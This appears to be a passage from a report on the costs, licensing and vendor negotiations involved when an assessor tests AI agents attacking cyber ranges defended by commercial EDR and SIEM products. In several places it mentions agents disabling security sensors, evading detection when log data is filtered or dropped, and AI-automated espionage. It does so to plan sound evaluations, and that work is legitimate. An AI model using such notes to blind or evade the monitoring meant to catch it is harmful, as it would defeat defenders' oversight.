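An assessor needs two numbers before asking for a quote. The total volume determines the bill under ingestion-based pricing:

**Total volume = hosts per copy × runs × (hours per run ÷ 24) × GB per host per day**

The peak daily volume determines how much daily capacity the assessor would need:

**Peak daily volume = hosts per copy × simultaneous copies × GB per host per day**

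Running more copies at once raises the peak daily data volume but leaves the total unchanged. Longer runs increase the total without raising the daily peak, as long as each run takes up most of a day.

The formula for the total needs the mean length of a run. A published median can be too low if a few runs last much longer than the rest. Models that fail may use all their allotted time and produce more data than models that succeed quickly. Neither formula includes the logs that machines send while the assessor builds the range, checks it and cleans up afterwards.

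The least certain input is the amount of data per host. Published measurements are hard to find, especially for machines under attack by an AI agent. The nearest official figure is the 500 MB of free security data per machine per day that Microsoft gives customers of Defender for Servers Plan 2, one of its server protection plans. This suggests that 0.5 GB per day is plausible for an ordinary server, but Microsoft may have chosen the allowance for commercial reasons. Detailed logging, which can record every program start and network connection, could produce several times as much.

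A short pilot gives a better estimate. The assessor can run one copy for a few hours without an agent, then run it again with an agent, and read the billed volume from the vendor's console. The volume on disk can differ from the billed volume. Elastic, for instance, measures data after adding fields to each record but before compressing it, so it can bill for more data than the machines sent or the storage holds.

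### A budget for 122 runs

In a 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models on two ranges, one existing and one new, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 43 of the runs to Claude Mythos 5 and 35 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models. The example below uses only the number of runs from this exercise, and its other inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
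|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | AISI's exercise |
| Hosts per copy | 30 | Assumption |
| Hours per run | 15.4 | Assumption, from GPT-6.2 Astra's median in Zero Energy |
| Simultaneous copies | 40 | Assumption |
| GB per host per day | 0.5, then 5 | Assumptions for ordinary and detailed logging |

With ordinary logging, the total is 30 × 122 × (15.4 ÷ 24) × 0.5, or about 1,174 GB. The peak is 30 × 40 × 0.5, or 600 GB a day. With detailed logging, both figures are ten times as high, about 11,743 GB in total and 6,000 GB a day at the peak.

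The assessor would need four rounds of runs, with 40 copies in each of the first three and two in the last. If each round starts as soon as the previous one ends, the exercise would take 61.6 hours. The range would send about 600 GB on the first day, 557 GB on the second and 17 GB on the third. A year's capacity at 600 GB a day is 219,000 GB, so the assessor would use about 0.5% of it.

| Way of paying | 0.5 GB per host per day | 5 GB per host per day |
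|---|---|---|
| Elastic, fuller package, one month's ingestion | $165 to $401 | $1,327 to $3,889 |
| Sentinel, standard price | $5,049 | $50,493 |
| Sentinel, 100 GB daily commitment for 31 days | $12,009 | $43,046 |
| Splunk Cloud, a year's capacity at the peak | About $720,000 (extrapolated) | About $7.2 million (extrapolated) |
| CrowdStrike or Google SIEM | No public price | No public price |

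The Elastic range uses Elastic's published rates for the first 100 GB and assumes the remaining data costs between $0.11 and $0.33 per GB. The Splunk figures multiply the peak daily volume by $1,200 a year per gigabyte of daily capacity, which is CostBench's price at 20 GB a day. An actual quote would probably be much lower, since CostBench's unit price already falls by about a quarter between 5 and 20 GB a day. But even at a tenth of the extrapolated price, a year of Splunk capacity would cost far more than Sentinel for this exercise.

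Sentinel's commitment saves money with detailed logging but not with ordinary logging. The assessor pays $296 a day for 31 days, or $9,176, although the range is active on only three of them. Microsoft also charges the discounted $2.96 for each gigabyte above the daily 100 GB, so on this schedule the discount makes up for the idle days once the total exceeds roughly 6,200 GB. An assessor who does not yet know the volume per host should therefore run the pilot at the standard price before committing.

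Longer runs would raise the total considerably. If every run lasted 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median in Zero Energy, the range would send about 3,248 GB with ordinary logging, and the standard Sentinel price would be about $13,966. The peak daily volume would stay at 600 GB.

The median model cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy was $168 per run, so 122 runs would cost about $20,500. Sentinel would add about a quarter to that bill with ordinary logging, but with detailed logging it would cost more than twice as much as the models.

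With ordinary logging, free allowances could remove most of the Sentinel charge. Each run produces about 9.6 GB, and Microsoft waives the charge for 10 GB a day in a new workspace. An assessor with 20 workspaces could do one run a day in each and finish all 122 runs in a week without paying for ingestion. With detailed logging, each run produces about 96 GB, so the waiver would cover only about a tenth of the data.

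The allowance in Defender for Servers Plan 2 is even larger. Microsoft pools it across all the machines in a subscription, so 1,200 machines would receive 600 GB a day, the same as the assumed peak. But it covers only certain types of data, including Windows security events, firewall logs and records from Sysmon, a Microsoft tool for detailed activity logging. The plan also costs money. An assessor should ask how Microsoft calculates the allowance for machines that exist for only part of a day.

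### How vendors count short-lived machines

The example has 1,200 hosts running at once. If the assessor rebuilds every machine for every run, it creates 3,660 machines in total. CrowdStrike's contract definition of an endpoint includes a virtual machine image, but it does not make clear whether the customer has to buy licenses for 1,200 endpoints or 3,660.

The difference is expensive at CrowdStrike's public prices. Falcon Enterprise, the cheapest of its published packages with EDR, costs $19.99 per device per month or $184.99 per year. One month costs $23,988 for 1,200 devices and $73,163 for 3,660. CrowdStrike offers new customers half off the first year until 7 December 2026, but a discounted year for 1,200 devices would still cost $110,988, more than four times the price of one month.

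CrowdStrike's Reserved Hourly Average Sensor license is better suited to temporary machines. CrowdStrike counts the sensors active at any point in each clock-hour, adds up the hourly counts for the past 28 days, and divides the sum by 672, the number of hours in 28 days. A machine that runs for all 28 days counts as one license, while one that exists for a single 15.4-hour run is active in 16 or 17 clock-hours and counts as about a fortieth of a license. All 3,660 machines would need 88 to 93 licenses.

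CrowdStrike's ordinary subscription uses weekly counts instead. ServiceNow makes software that tracks other companies' licenses, and its *License usage breakdown for CrowdStrike products* describes the metric as the average of four consecutive weekly counts, each covering the endpoints active in the previous seven days. If the assessor did all 122 runs in one week, the average would be 915 endpoints if every rebuilt machine counts separately, or 300 if the rebuilt machines keep their identities.

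| Counting rule | Licenses in the example | Cost at $184.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly average over 28 days | 88 to 93 | $16,279 to $17,204 |
| Average of four weekly counts, rebuilt machines keep their identities | 300 | $55,497 |
| Average of four weekly counts, every rebuilt machine counts | 915 | $169,266 |
| All hosts that run at the same time | 1,200 | $221,988 |
| Every machine created during the exercise | 3,660 | $677,063 |

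The last column uses the annual Falcon Enterprise price throughout, only to make the rows comparable. CrowdStrike does not publish a separate price for hourly licenses and may charge more for them.

CrowdStrike's contract limits use to the quantity in the order. An assessor with 93 licenses and 1,200 active sensors would be within that limit if the order counts hourly averages, but far over it if the order counts devices. The order should therefore state the license metric and how it counts a rebuilt machine. The assessor can also test this in a pilot. CrowdStrike's *Sensor Usage* describes an interface that reports hourly and weekly averages based on unique AIDs, the identifiers of individual sensors. If the count rises after the assessor rebuilds one machine, that machine has probably received a new identifier.

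Microsoft charges for its server EDR by the hour, which suits a range. Microsoft's *Innovate anywhere with Azure* lists Defender for Servers Plan 1 at about $4.91 per server per month, or about two-thirds of a cent per hour. At that rate, the example's 56,364 machine-hours would cost about $380. The plan covers servers, so an assessor needs to check how to license a range's Windows workstations.

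These savings depend on how the assessor switches machines off. Microsoft continues to bill for an Azure virtual machine shut down from inside Windows, because the machine still occupies hardware. The charge ends only when the customer deallocates the machine, which releases the hardware. If all 3,660 machines stayed allocated for a month, Plan 1 would cost about $18,000. For servers outside Azure, Microsoft stops billing after 15 to 30 minutes without a signal from the machine.

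### Keeping, searching and exporting the data

An assessor may need the logs long after the last run, for example if a vendor disputes a result or a new model prompts a review of earlier results. Sentinel keeps data for 90 days at no extra charge. Keeping the example's 1,174 GB searchable for the remaining nine months of a year would cost about $117 a month, or $1,057 in total.

Microsoft's cheaper store, the data lake, would cost about $5 a month for the same data, or $46 in all. Microsoft charges $0.026 per GB per month there and assumes that compression reduces all data to a sixth of its size. Searches cost an extra $0.005 per uncompressed GB scanned, so searching all the example's data once would cost about $6. Each search through the detailed logs would cost about $59, so repeated searches of those logs would add up faster.

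CrowdStrike's SIEM keeps data for seven days by default, though customers can pay for up to 36 months. A week is too short to analyze 122 runs carefully, and if the exercise lasts longer than that, the assessor could lose the first run's logs while later runs are still under way. The assessor should export each run's data as soon as the run ends. CrowdStrike's terms let customers download their data before the contract ends, after which the company deletes it according to the retention period they bought.

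Google includes 12 months of data retention, which would be enough for most studies. If the customer chooses longer retention, Google calculates the charge from the total volume ingested and bills it a month later. Storing a small sample of important runs elsewhere would be cheaper.

Elastic charges for retention from the start, at $0.019 per GB per month or more, so retaining the example's data would cost at least $22 a month. It also charges for data that leaves its service, including search results. The first 50 GB are free and the rest costs $0.05 per GB, so exporting all the ordinary logs would cost about $56.

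### Minimum purchases and exceeded limits

Minimum terms can cost more than the data. An assessor who commits to a daily volume in Sentinel has to wait 31 days before lowering it or leaving the scheme. Microsoft also applies each commitment to one workspace, so customers can't combine workspaces to reach it. According to UnderDefense, however, workspaces in the same region can share a commitment through a dedicated cluster if together they take in at least 100 GB a day.

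Monthly billing fits a short exercise better than an annual subscription. UnderDefense recommends it for short projects that use CrowdStrike, and reports that CrowdStrike refunds annual purchases in full if the customer cancels within 30 days. But CrowdStrike's standard terms make orders non-cancellable, so an assessor relying on the refund should get written confirmation that it applies to their order.

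A Google customer can lose prepaid data by letting the contract expire. Google keeps the service running while the two sides arrange a renewal, but it charges the list price during that period and does not apply unused credits from the old contract. An assessor that buys a large pool of data for several models should check that the last model will be available before the contract ends.

The most dangerous limit for a test is one that causes the product to discard data. CrowdStrike's free SIEM allowance covers 10 GB a day from sources other than CrowdStrike's own sensors. Beyond that, the SIEM discards data unless the customer has a larger subscription. If all the example's data came from such sources, the allowance would run out after 24 minutes with ordinary logging and after less than three minutes with detailed logging. The SIEM would then miss most of the attack, and an assessor who had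 not noticed the limit might conclude that the agent had evaded detection.

Sentinel, Elastic and Google continue to take in data and charge for it, so the test is not interrupted but may go over budget, for instance when an agent starts a scan that generates millions of log entries. Google charges its negotiated rate for the excess. According to the forum reply to mustafag1, Splunk's older daily licenses allowed a customer to exceed the limit on five days in 30. The example has only two heavy days, so a much smaller license might have been enough under that rule. Relying on this without Splunk's agreement would be unwise, since the range would exceed a 20 GB license thirtyfold.

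An assessor should set a spending alert and record the incoming data volume for every run. A sudden drop can mean that the product has reached a limit, a sensor has lost its connection, or the agent has disabled a sensor, and only the last of these is a result about the model.

### Ways to cut the cost

The assessor can filter out records that it does not expect to need before sending them. Elastic's customers can choose which telemetry their endpoints collect, and Microsoft's can filter Windows security events before they leave the machine. But if a detection rule depends on one of the missing records, the agent would escape an alert that a normally configured product would have raised.

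Sentinel's alert rules do not work on data in its data lake, so sending everything there would archive the attack without testing the SIEM. Ingestion and processing would cost about $176 in the example with ordinary logging, compared with $5,049 at the standard price. A better design would send the records that alert rules use to the standard tier and the rest to the lake. The assessor can use the pilot to find out which records the rules use, and should then keep the same filter for every model.

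Another option is to send only alerts. Sentinel takes in alerts from Microsoft's Defender products for free but charges for many of their raw logs. With alerts alone, an assessor could still measure how long the EDR took to first react, but could not tell whether the SIEM would have connected the traces in separate logs.

All the copies of the range can report to a single account, so they share a commitment and the assessor configures the rules only once. This works badly if the product cannot tell the copies apart. Forty clones of one range may have the same machine names, user accounts and internal addresses. A rule that looks for one user logging in to many machines could then combine harmless logins from different copies into a false alert. Attacks in one copy might also make the product more likely to flag activity in the others, much as leftover alerts affected later runs in Prinos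 and Brush's lab.

Giving each copy unique names and a label reduces the problem, but the assessor should check that the detection rules use the label. Separate workspaces are safer and cost nothing extra at Sentinel's standard price, although each one needs the same rules and settings.

**Local storage.** A self-hosted SIEM avoids the charge per gigabyte, and UnderDefense notes that customers can download Elastic's software for free. The assessor still has to pay for servers and staff to run them. On the busiest day in the example, the servers would have to take in about 7 MB per second with ordinary logging, or about 70 MB per second with detailed logging, and search the data quickly enough to raise timely alerts. If the servers fall behind, the measured time until the first alert will depend partly on the assessor's hardware.

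Local storage can also supplement a commercial SIEM. The assessor keeps a complete set of logs on its own disks and sends the vendor only what the detection rules need. If the results look strange, the assessor can search the full set for records it did not send.

Running fewer copies at once lowers the peak and the number of simultaneous devices without reducing the number of runs. It does not affect the ingestion charge at Sentinel's standard price. The Falcon column in the table assumes that billing is monthly at $19.99 and that only simultaneous hosts count.

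| Copies at once | Peak at 0.5 GB per host | Hosts at once | Duration | Falcon Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 GB a day | 1,200 | 2.6 days | $23,988 for one month |
| 10 | 150 GB a day | 300 | 8.3 days | $5,997 for one month |
| 4 | 60 GB a day | 120 | 19.9 days | $2,399 for one month |
| 1 | 15 GB a day | 30 | 78.3 days | $1,799 for three months |

Using four copies instead of 40 would save about nine-tenths of the device cost, and the exercise would still finish within a month. Using a single copy would save little more, unless the license is priced by daily capacity. A single copy's 15 GB a day would fit within the Splunk license that CostBench lists at $24,000 a year, but the exercise would take eleven weeks.

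A longer exercise also gives the vendor more time to update the product between runs. Mixing the models throughout the schedule makes an update less likely to affect only one of them. The assessor should also record the sensor version and detection settings at the start of every run.

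## What vendors want in return for cooperating

Under terms like CrowdStrike's, an assessor needs the vendor's permission to run the test and to publish the result. The vendor can refuse either, even if the assessor has the budget to buy the product, so the assessor has to offer something else the vendor values.

Neither the accounts of Zero Energy nor Prinos and Brush's study contains a vendor agreement that an assessor could copy. The best evidence of what vendors would ask for comes from their contracts and from ordinary product tests, in which labs attack security products to see how well they work.

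### What a vendor can gain and lose

Ordinary product tests give vendors a chance to earn something they can advertise. The test lab AV-Comparatives put 12 products through 50 attack scenarios each for its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025*, and ten earned a certificate.

A range test measures the AI model and does not certify the vendor's product. If the agent takes over the network, people will hear that an AI beat the product. If the agent fails, the good result may last only until the next model. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so a vendor that had advertised its product's success against Sol would soon have regretted it.

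The vendor also risks criminals learning from the report how to evade its product, and its engineers have to spend time helping the assessor and checking the results.

The vendor can learn about a weakness before a real attacker uses it, and can get credit when its product detects an attack without stopping it. AV-Comparatives estimates the cost of each attack from how early the product reacted. If the product reports an attack in the first of three phases but does not block it, the attack counts for 12.5% of the cost of a full breach, compared with 100% for an attack it never notices. If an AI assessor publishes the time of the first serious alert as well as the takeover rate, a product can do well even in runs where the agent succeeds.

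Another AV-Comparatives test would suit a range even better. In the *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the lab carried out a 14-stage attack while all the products ran in detection-only mode. In a range set up this way, an agent could go as far as its skill allowed, and the vendor would get a record of every stage its product detected. But the test would not show whether automatic blocking would have stopped the agent.

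### Documented and inferred demands

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) is the fullest written statement of what vendors and testers expect from each other. Ten of the 15 members of this version's working group came from vendors, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and two came from test labs. Their employers did not necessarily endorse the standard, so it shows what vendors and testers could agree on rather than what CrowdStrike would insist on. The standard is still in use, and AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists an August 2026 test of products from 15 vendors.

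The standard covers tests of how well a security product works. It was not written for AI assessors, who want to know how well a model attacks. An assessor can still offer to follow it, because vendors already know the rules.

| Demand | Status | Basis | Cost to an AI assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Documented | AMTSO requires it | Low, if the notice need not name the model |
| A say in configuration | Documented | AMTSO lets vendors audit settings; AV-Comparatives applies the settings they request | The range may be better defended than ordinary networks |
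| Early results | Documented | AMTSO encourages testers to share them | The vendor learns about an unreleased model |
| Time to fix gaps | Inferred | AMTSO wants vendors to get the information they need for repairs, but sets no waiting period | Delay |
| A right to comment | Documented | AMTSO publishes vendors' comments | Low |
| Anonymity after a poor result | Documented | AV-Comparatives offers it to uncertified vendors | Readers cannot tell which defence failed |
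| Quotable results after a good one | Inferred as a condition; the advertising is documented | Elastic, Microsoft and Bitdefender advertise their scores | The advertisement may look like an endorsement |
| No ranking against rivals | Inferred as a condition; the contract term is documented | CrowdStrike forbids competitive benchmarking except for the customer's internal use | Low, if the range contains one product |
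| Records of how AI agents attack | Inferred as a condition; the right to reuse data is documented | CrowdStrike may reuse much of what its sensor collects | Possible breach of the promise of secrecy to the AI developer |

### Notice and configuration

AMTSO requires testers to send vendors a test plan between five business days and two months before the test. Only Monday to Thursday count as business days, so the minimum notice is more than a calendar week. The plan must explain the test's purpose, the types of threat, the product settings and the scoring.

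AI assessors often don't know exactly when a model will arrive. AMTSO lets testers give a window of up to three months for the start date, which should be enough for most model releases. The notice could describe the cyber range and the type of attacker without naming the model or its developer. The assessor can also ask AMTSO to keep the test plan private until the test is published.

A vendor that receives notice can ask to be left out, but AMTSO does not require the tester to agree unless the test plan offered that option. This rule does not give an assessor a license, so the assessor still needs a way to get the product. AMTSO also bars participating vendors from interfering with "legally obtained" products, but that would be of little help to an assessor whose contract forbids the test.

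Vendors also want to check that the tester has set up their products properly. Under AMTSO's standard, a vendor that formally takes part may audit how its product is configured through logs, screenshots or videos. AMTSO encourages testers to let vendors into the test environment, but an AI assessor should probably offer screenshots instead, since a visit could reveal the range's layout.

AMTSO considers it unfair to test a product with disabled features unless the test plan provides for this. When a cloud-managed product is tested in an isolated range, the assessor should therefore state in the plan which features will not work. Otherwise, the vendor will have grounds to object to a bad result.

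AV-Comparatives gives vendors much more influence than an audit does. In 2025 it asked them which default settings they wanted to change, then made the changes with their engineers. CrowdStrike had everything set to "Extra Aggressive", the maximum in its product. It also used early-release versions of its sensor and added a workflow that automatically isolates devices after an identity is compromised. Elastic's only listed change made its malware detection more aggressive. Kaspersky left its sandbox, which examines suspicious files, switched off.

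If something goes badly wrong during a test, AMTSO expects the tester to contact the vendor before declaring the product defective. Its example is a detection rate that falls from 90% one month to zero the next. In an AI test, such a fall could come from a fault in the range or from an agent that had learned to switch off the sensor, which could be the study's most important finding. The assessor should therefore save its evidence before calling the vendor and avoid changing the settings until it knows the cause.

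### Early results, repairs and comments

Vendors usually see some results before the public does. AMTSO encourages testers to share initial results and leave time for feedback, though testers may limit this to vendors that formally take part or pay for extra services. If only some vendors took part in the dispute process, testers have to state this in the published results. AV-Comparatives sent details of missed scenarios to all 12 vendors in its 2025 test.

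A vendor that sees range test results before publication learns about the model as well as its own product. If the report is due on the day of the model's release, the vendor would learn beforehand that a new model exists and roughly how well it attacks networks. The assessor needs the developer's permission to share results early, even if it shares only the product's alerts and a few figures.

A vendor will probably want time to fix a serious gap before the report is published. If the report describes a working way past the product, every customer is exposed once it is published until the vendor updates the product. That vendors will ask for a delay is an inference, since AMTSO encourages testers to provide enough information to diagnose and ideally fix a problem, but does not require them to delay publication until the vendor has done so.

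A long delay would hurt an AI assessor. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing. If a vendor had been entitled to a 60-day delay, the report would have appeared in mid-January. The takeover rate does not help criminals much, so the assessor could publish it on time and withhold only the details of the evasion.

A right to comment is a much smaller concession. Under AMTSO's rules, vendors that formally take part can publish comments on the test and their own results on AMTSO's website. The tester may reply once to each comment, and the tester's report must link prominently to the comments page. A vendor that stays out is entitled to publish only its reason for doing so, which it must submit at the start of the test. AMTSO reviews any other comments from such vendors but need not publish them.

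The chance to publish a reply gives vendors a reason to engage before they know the result. It also helps protect the assessor in a dispute, since the judge in the NSS case thought that CrowdStrike could answer a faulty report in public.

Testers also benefit, because vendors that take part must answer questions within five business days and disclose any feature they know prevents accurate testing. AMTSO promises to defend tests that comply with its standard against accusations of improper behaviour, and offers to help with arbitration. It is unclear whether AMTSO would do either for a test of an AI model.

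### Names, rankings and advertising

AV-Comparatives has gradually restricted anonymity in its main endpoint test. In the 2023 test, eight of the 12 vendors kept their results private, according to the lab's *4 out of 12 Cybersecurity Leaders Shine*. Its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2024* (2024) included anonymous vendors' scores under labels such as "Vendor A" and "Vendor B", and announced that in future only vendors without certification could hide their names.

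In 2025, two vendors used the option to remain unnamed in AV-Comparatives' report. The report still gives their products' combined scores, 89.7% and 91.7%, which were below the 92% needed for certification. In the next round, in September 2026, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

Vendors get more protection in some of the lab's other tests. In the 2026 detection test, AV-Comparatives published the names of nine certified products and gave the other vendors private feedback. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and SentinelOne are not on the list, which could mean that they failed or that they did not enter. In 2025, AV-Comparatives also published reports only for vendors that passed its test of whether attackers could tamper with security products. That test is close to what an AI assessor would measure when an agent tries to disable an EDR sensor.

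An assessor could agree not to name the vendor and still publish the model's result. It should not agree to withhold the whole result if the product performs poorly. Withholding a failure in a product test deprives buyers of information about one product, but in an AI test it would also hide that a model can beat a commercial defence, which is what the assessor set out to learn.

Anonymity is harder to maintain when a range uses a single product than when a test includes 12. A government institute may have to publish what it buys, and anyone who uses the product could recognize it from a detailed description of its alerts. An assessor should therefore limit any promise of anonymity to disclosures it controls.

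CrowdStrike bans competitive benchmarking, but it seems to accept some comparisons if it has agreed to the conditions. It took part in the 2025 AV-Comparatives test, which printed its score next to those of nine named rivals. Its combined score of 97.7% was the seventh best of the 12. Certification probably makes ranking more acceptable, because a vendor in seventh place can still advertise that it passed.

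Vendors value results they can quote. Bitdefender (2026) announced "100% Prevention and Near-Perfect Detection Rates" on 15 September, the same day AV-Comparatives announced the test results. Elastic used its 2025 scores to sell to the US military and intelligence agencies in *It's time for the defense and intelligence community to upgrade endpoint security*, describing them as near-perfect prevention with minimal false positives. That is a fair summary of a 99.3% score and one wrongly blocked action, but Elastic did not mention that it had made the product's malware detection more aggressive for the test.

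Microsoft has used MITRE's product evaluations in the same way. On an undated page about an older round, Microsoft advertised "100% protection" and contrasted its single incident per attack with the multiple alerts from "many other vendors". MITRE does not rank products, but vendors can still make their own comparisons. Microsoft also wrote on the page that it took part with capabilities and configurations it expected customers to use, so vendors in that round evidently had some say in how MITRE tested their products.

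A quotation from a government institute could help a vendor more than one from a test lab, because buyers may take it as official approval. AMTSO requires testers to state how others may use their results, and vendors that take part must try to link to the compliance information whenever they cite the test. An AI assessor could ask vendors to include the same link, the name of the model and the date, so that buyers do not mistake an old success for evidence of protection against newer models.

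CrowdStrike can get some publicity from the purchase alone. Its standard terms allow it to display a customer's name and logo, but not in a way that suggests the customer endorses a specific product. The customer can opt out by email, and an institute that wants to appear neutral should do so when it places the order.

### Telemetry as payment

An AI assessor can produce records that a security vendor would struggle to get elsewhere. Real attackers already use AI. AV-Comparatives began its announcement of the 2026 results with a state-linked group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign. A vendor that sees such an attack on a customer's network may not know whether an AI was involved, which model it was or what the attacker was trying to do at each step, but an assessor knows all of this about the attacks in its own tests.

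Under its standard terms, CrowdStrike already receives part of this payment without asking for it. The terms divide the data from a customer's machines into several categories:

- **Customer Data** is data that the customer's machines generate and the product sends to CrowdStrike. It counts as the customer's confidential information.
- **Threat Actor Data** includes malicious or potentially malicious code, commands, processes and techniques that are "potentially related to unauthorized third parties".
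- **Execution Profile/Metric Data** is machine-generated data about what programs do. It includes commands, scripts, program files and network activity.

The last two categories exclude personal data and anything that identifies the customer. Under the terms, neither category is Customer Data or the customer's confidential information. CrowdStrike uses the data it collects to warn and protect other customers, study trends, and improve or develop its products. It promises not to identify the customer to other customers when doing so.

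Execution Profile/Metric Data covers an AI agent's commands and scripts in a range, whether or not anybody authorised them. Threat Actor Data may cover the commands too. The assessor has authorised the attack, so the agent is arguably not an "unauthorized third party", but the word "potentially" makes the category wide.

The table shows how CrowdStrike's terms would probably apply if an unreleased model wrote a new script, copied it to a Windows machine with a Falcon sensor, and used it to steal a password. The classifications are an interpretation of the definitions, which CrowdStrike did not write with AI tests in mind.

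| Record | Probable category | What CrowdStrike may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The script and the commands that ran it | Execution Profile/Metric Data, perhaps also Threat Actor Data | Reuse it to protect other customers and develop products |
| A machine name that includes the institute's name | Customer Data | Use it, but keep it confidential and not identify the institute to other customers |
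| The alert that Falcon raised | CrowdStrike Data | Use it as part of its own product |
| The agent's prompts and reasoning, on a server without a sensor | None | Nothing, because Falcon does not collect them |

The last row limits what the vendor learns. The sensor records what happens on the machines it protects, so the vendor sees the agent's actions but not the plans behind them. But if the assessor runs the agent's own software on a protected machine, the sensor may also record the agent's tools, and possibly prompts or model names that appear in commands.

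CrowdStrike may be able to keep the attack data after the contract ends. It must delete Customer Data and, on request, destroy confidential information, but these duties do not clearly apply to the other two categories of data. An assessor therefore could not be sure of keeping a promise to an AI developer to delete all traces of a test.

An AI developer could object to this because the promise not to identify the customer protects the assessor's name but does not mention the developer or the model. CrowdStrike could also recognise a new technique in the data and warn its customers about it before the developer has announced the model. The confidentiality section also protects information that a customer holds in confidence for somebody else, so the developer could argue that it covers its secrets. But the specific exclusion of attack data counts against that argument, and a developer would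 not want to rely on it.

The objection is stronger when the vendor also builds AI models, as Google and Microsoft do. If OpenAI let an assessor test an unreleased model against Google's SIEM, Google, a direct competitor, could receive detailed logs of what the model did. The developer would have good reason to ask whether Google's or Microsoft's terms would let other parts of the company use such logs.

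A developer might still want to share the records. If its model can get past a widely used product, the vendor could use the records to improve detection before the model's public release. This would reduce the harm from misuse and make the release easier to justify. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about timing, since a developer that refuses to share anything two months before a release might agree on release day.

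The assessor has the most to offer a vendor when it controls which data the vendor receives. If an ordinary cloud-connected sensor has already sent all its telemetry to the vendor, the assessor gains little by offering it. In an isolated range, the vendor gets only what the assessor chooses to share. Elastic advertises that its endpoint product works on networks with no outside connection, so an assessor could run the whole test on such a network and later offer the vendor selected logs.

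Even with a connected sensor, the vendor lacks the assessor's timeline of the agent's actions. That timeline is valuable because without it, the vendor has a large amount of data but no reliable way to tell which malicious steps its product missed.

An assessor should be careful about how it passes findings to a vendor. CrowdStrike treats customers' suggestions, including bug fixes, as non-confidential and may use them for any purpose without payment. It promises only not to name the customer publicly as the source. An email explaining how an unreleased model disabled CrowdStrike's sensor might count as such a suggestion.

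### What AI developers can offer

Developers can offer vendors early use of the model itself, which assessors usually cannot do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public. Technology vendors that signed up to Project Glasswing could use the model to find and fix software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

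A security vendor could use such access to search its own sensor and console for vulnerabilities before attackers get a similar model, which is probably worth more to it than a good score. But Glasswing was an arrangement for repairing software, and the magazine does not report that vendors had to let anyone test their detection products in return. Glasswing shows that developers have something vendors want, but not that vendors would let bad results be published to get it.

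A developer could give a vendor early access to its model if the vendor let an independent assessor test the vendor's product and publish the result. But the vendor could then practise against the same model that the assessor was about to use. AMTSO considers it unfair to show some vendors the test samples in advance but not others, and expects testers to disclose any earlier exposure they know about. Early access to the attacking model raises the same problem. It would be safer to give the vendor access after the assessor's runs, or at least to report when the vendor got it.

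The arrangement could also weaken the assessor's independence. A vendor that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason not to contradict the developer's account of the test. If the developer also pays the assessor, both parties that could challenge a result have a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the developer.

CrowdStrike and Meta made a different kind of exchange when they developed CyberSOCEval, a benchmark that tests how well AI models do the work of security analysts, such as interpreting malware and threat reports. CrowdStrike contributed its expertise, and Meta got a way to measure whether its models are useful for defence. This cooperation is easier for CrowdStrike because the benchmark scores the models and not its own product, Falcon. If a vendor is willing to help build such a benchmark, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would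 let an AI agent attack its product and allow the result to be published.

### Whether cooperation biases the results

Critics can reasonably object that a vendor with so much influence will make its product look better than it is. AV-Comparatives' tests show three ways this could happen.

The vendor may tune the product for the test. CrowdStrike's maximum settings in 2025 may have been stricter than the ones many customers use, since customers have to worry about false alarms. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample" for a version that a vendor has made especially good for a test and does not distribute widely. Vendors that formally take part must disclose any such differences, and AMTSO forbids all vendors from changing a product during a test to affect the result.

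These rules depend heavily on the vendor's honesty. A vendor can change a cloud service without the tester noticing and can recognise the range from its telemetry. AMTSO also allows ordinary updates during a test.

AV-Comparatives' test can penalise aggressive settings. The lab opens clean files, visits clean websites and runs administrators' tools under those settings, and marks down products that block or report them. It recorded no such errors for CrowdStrike, despite the product's maximum settings. This makes the tuning less suspicious, although the lab's sample of harmless activity is much smaller than a large company's. An AI range without simulated users has no such check, so a vendor could turn every setting up without being penalised for false alarms.

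A second source of bias is that vendors that expect to do badly can stay away, so the products assessors are allowed to test may be better than average. Eight vendors kept their results private in 2023, which gives some idea of how common reluctance was, though some may have had reasons other than a poor score.

Withheld failures have a similar effect, and the 2025 test allows a rough estimate of its size. The ten named products had an average combined score of 97.9%, and including the two anonymous products lowered the average to 96.7%. Leaving those two out would have raised the average by only about one percentage point, but it would have cut the average shortfall by more than a third, from 3.3 to 2.1 points. Readers would have considerably underestimated how often such products fall short.

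All three biases make the network harder to attack than a typical one, so they make the model look less dangerous. If an agent beats a product that the vendor's own engineers have configured, the result is more convincing than a success against default settings. But if the agent fails, the assessor has learned little about how it would perform against companies with weaker products or less careful staff.

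Vendors reply that testers who work without them often get the configuration wrong. NSS, for example, admitted that it had tested Falcon with prevention switched off. AV-Comparatives defends its own practice by pointing out that companies normally configure business products according to the vendor's guidelines, often with help from the vendor's experts. AMTSO warns that opaque or unfair tests can mislead buyers and make vendors spend money on satisfying testers instead of detecting threats.

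The reply is right about the risk of misconfiguration, since an assessor's staff may know a lot about AI agents but very little about a particular EDR. A product with a missing component would make the model look more capable than it is. This justifies letting the vendor check the settings but not choose the strictest ones, because real companies also make configuration mistakes. AV-Comparatives describes its vendor-assisted settings as typical of companies with their own security teams, but gives no figures on how many companies use them.

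An assessor can deal with much of this disagreement by testing the product in two configurations, one with the vendor's ordinary recommended settings and one with whatever settings the vendor's engineers choose for the test. If the agent wins against both, the argument about tuning hardly matters. If it wins only against the recommended settings, customers learn from the difference how much they could gain by changing their settings, and the vendor might be happy to publish that result. Testing both configurations roughly doubles the number of runs, so an assessor with a small budget may have to test only its strongest model against the engineers' settings.

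## Negotiating a research license, clause by clause

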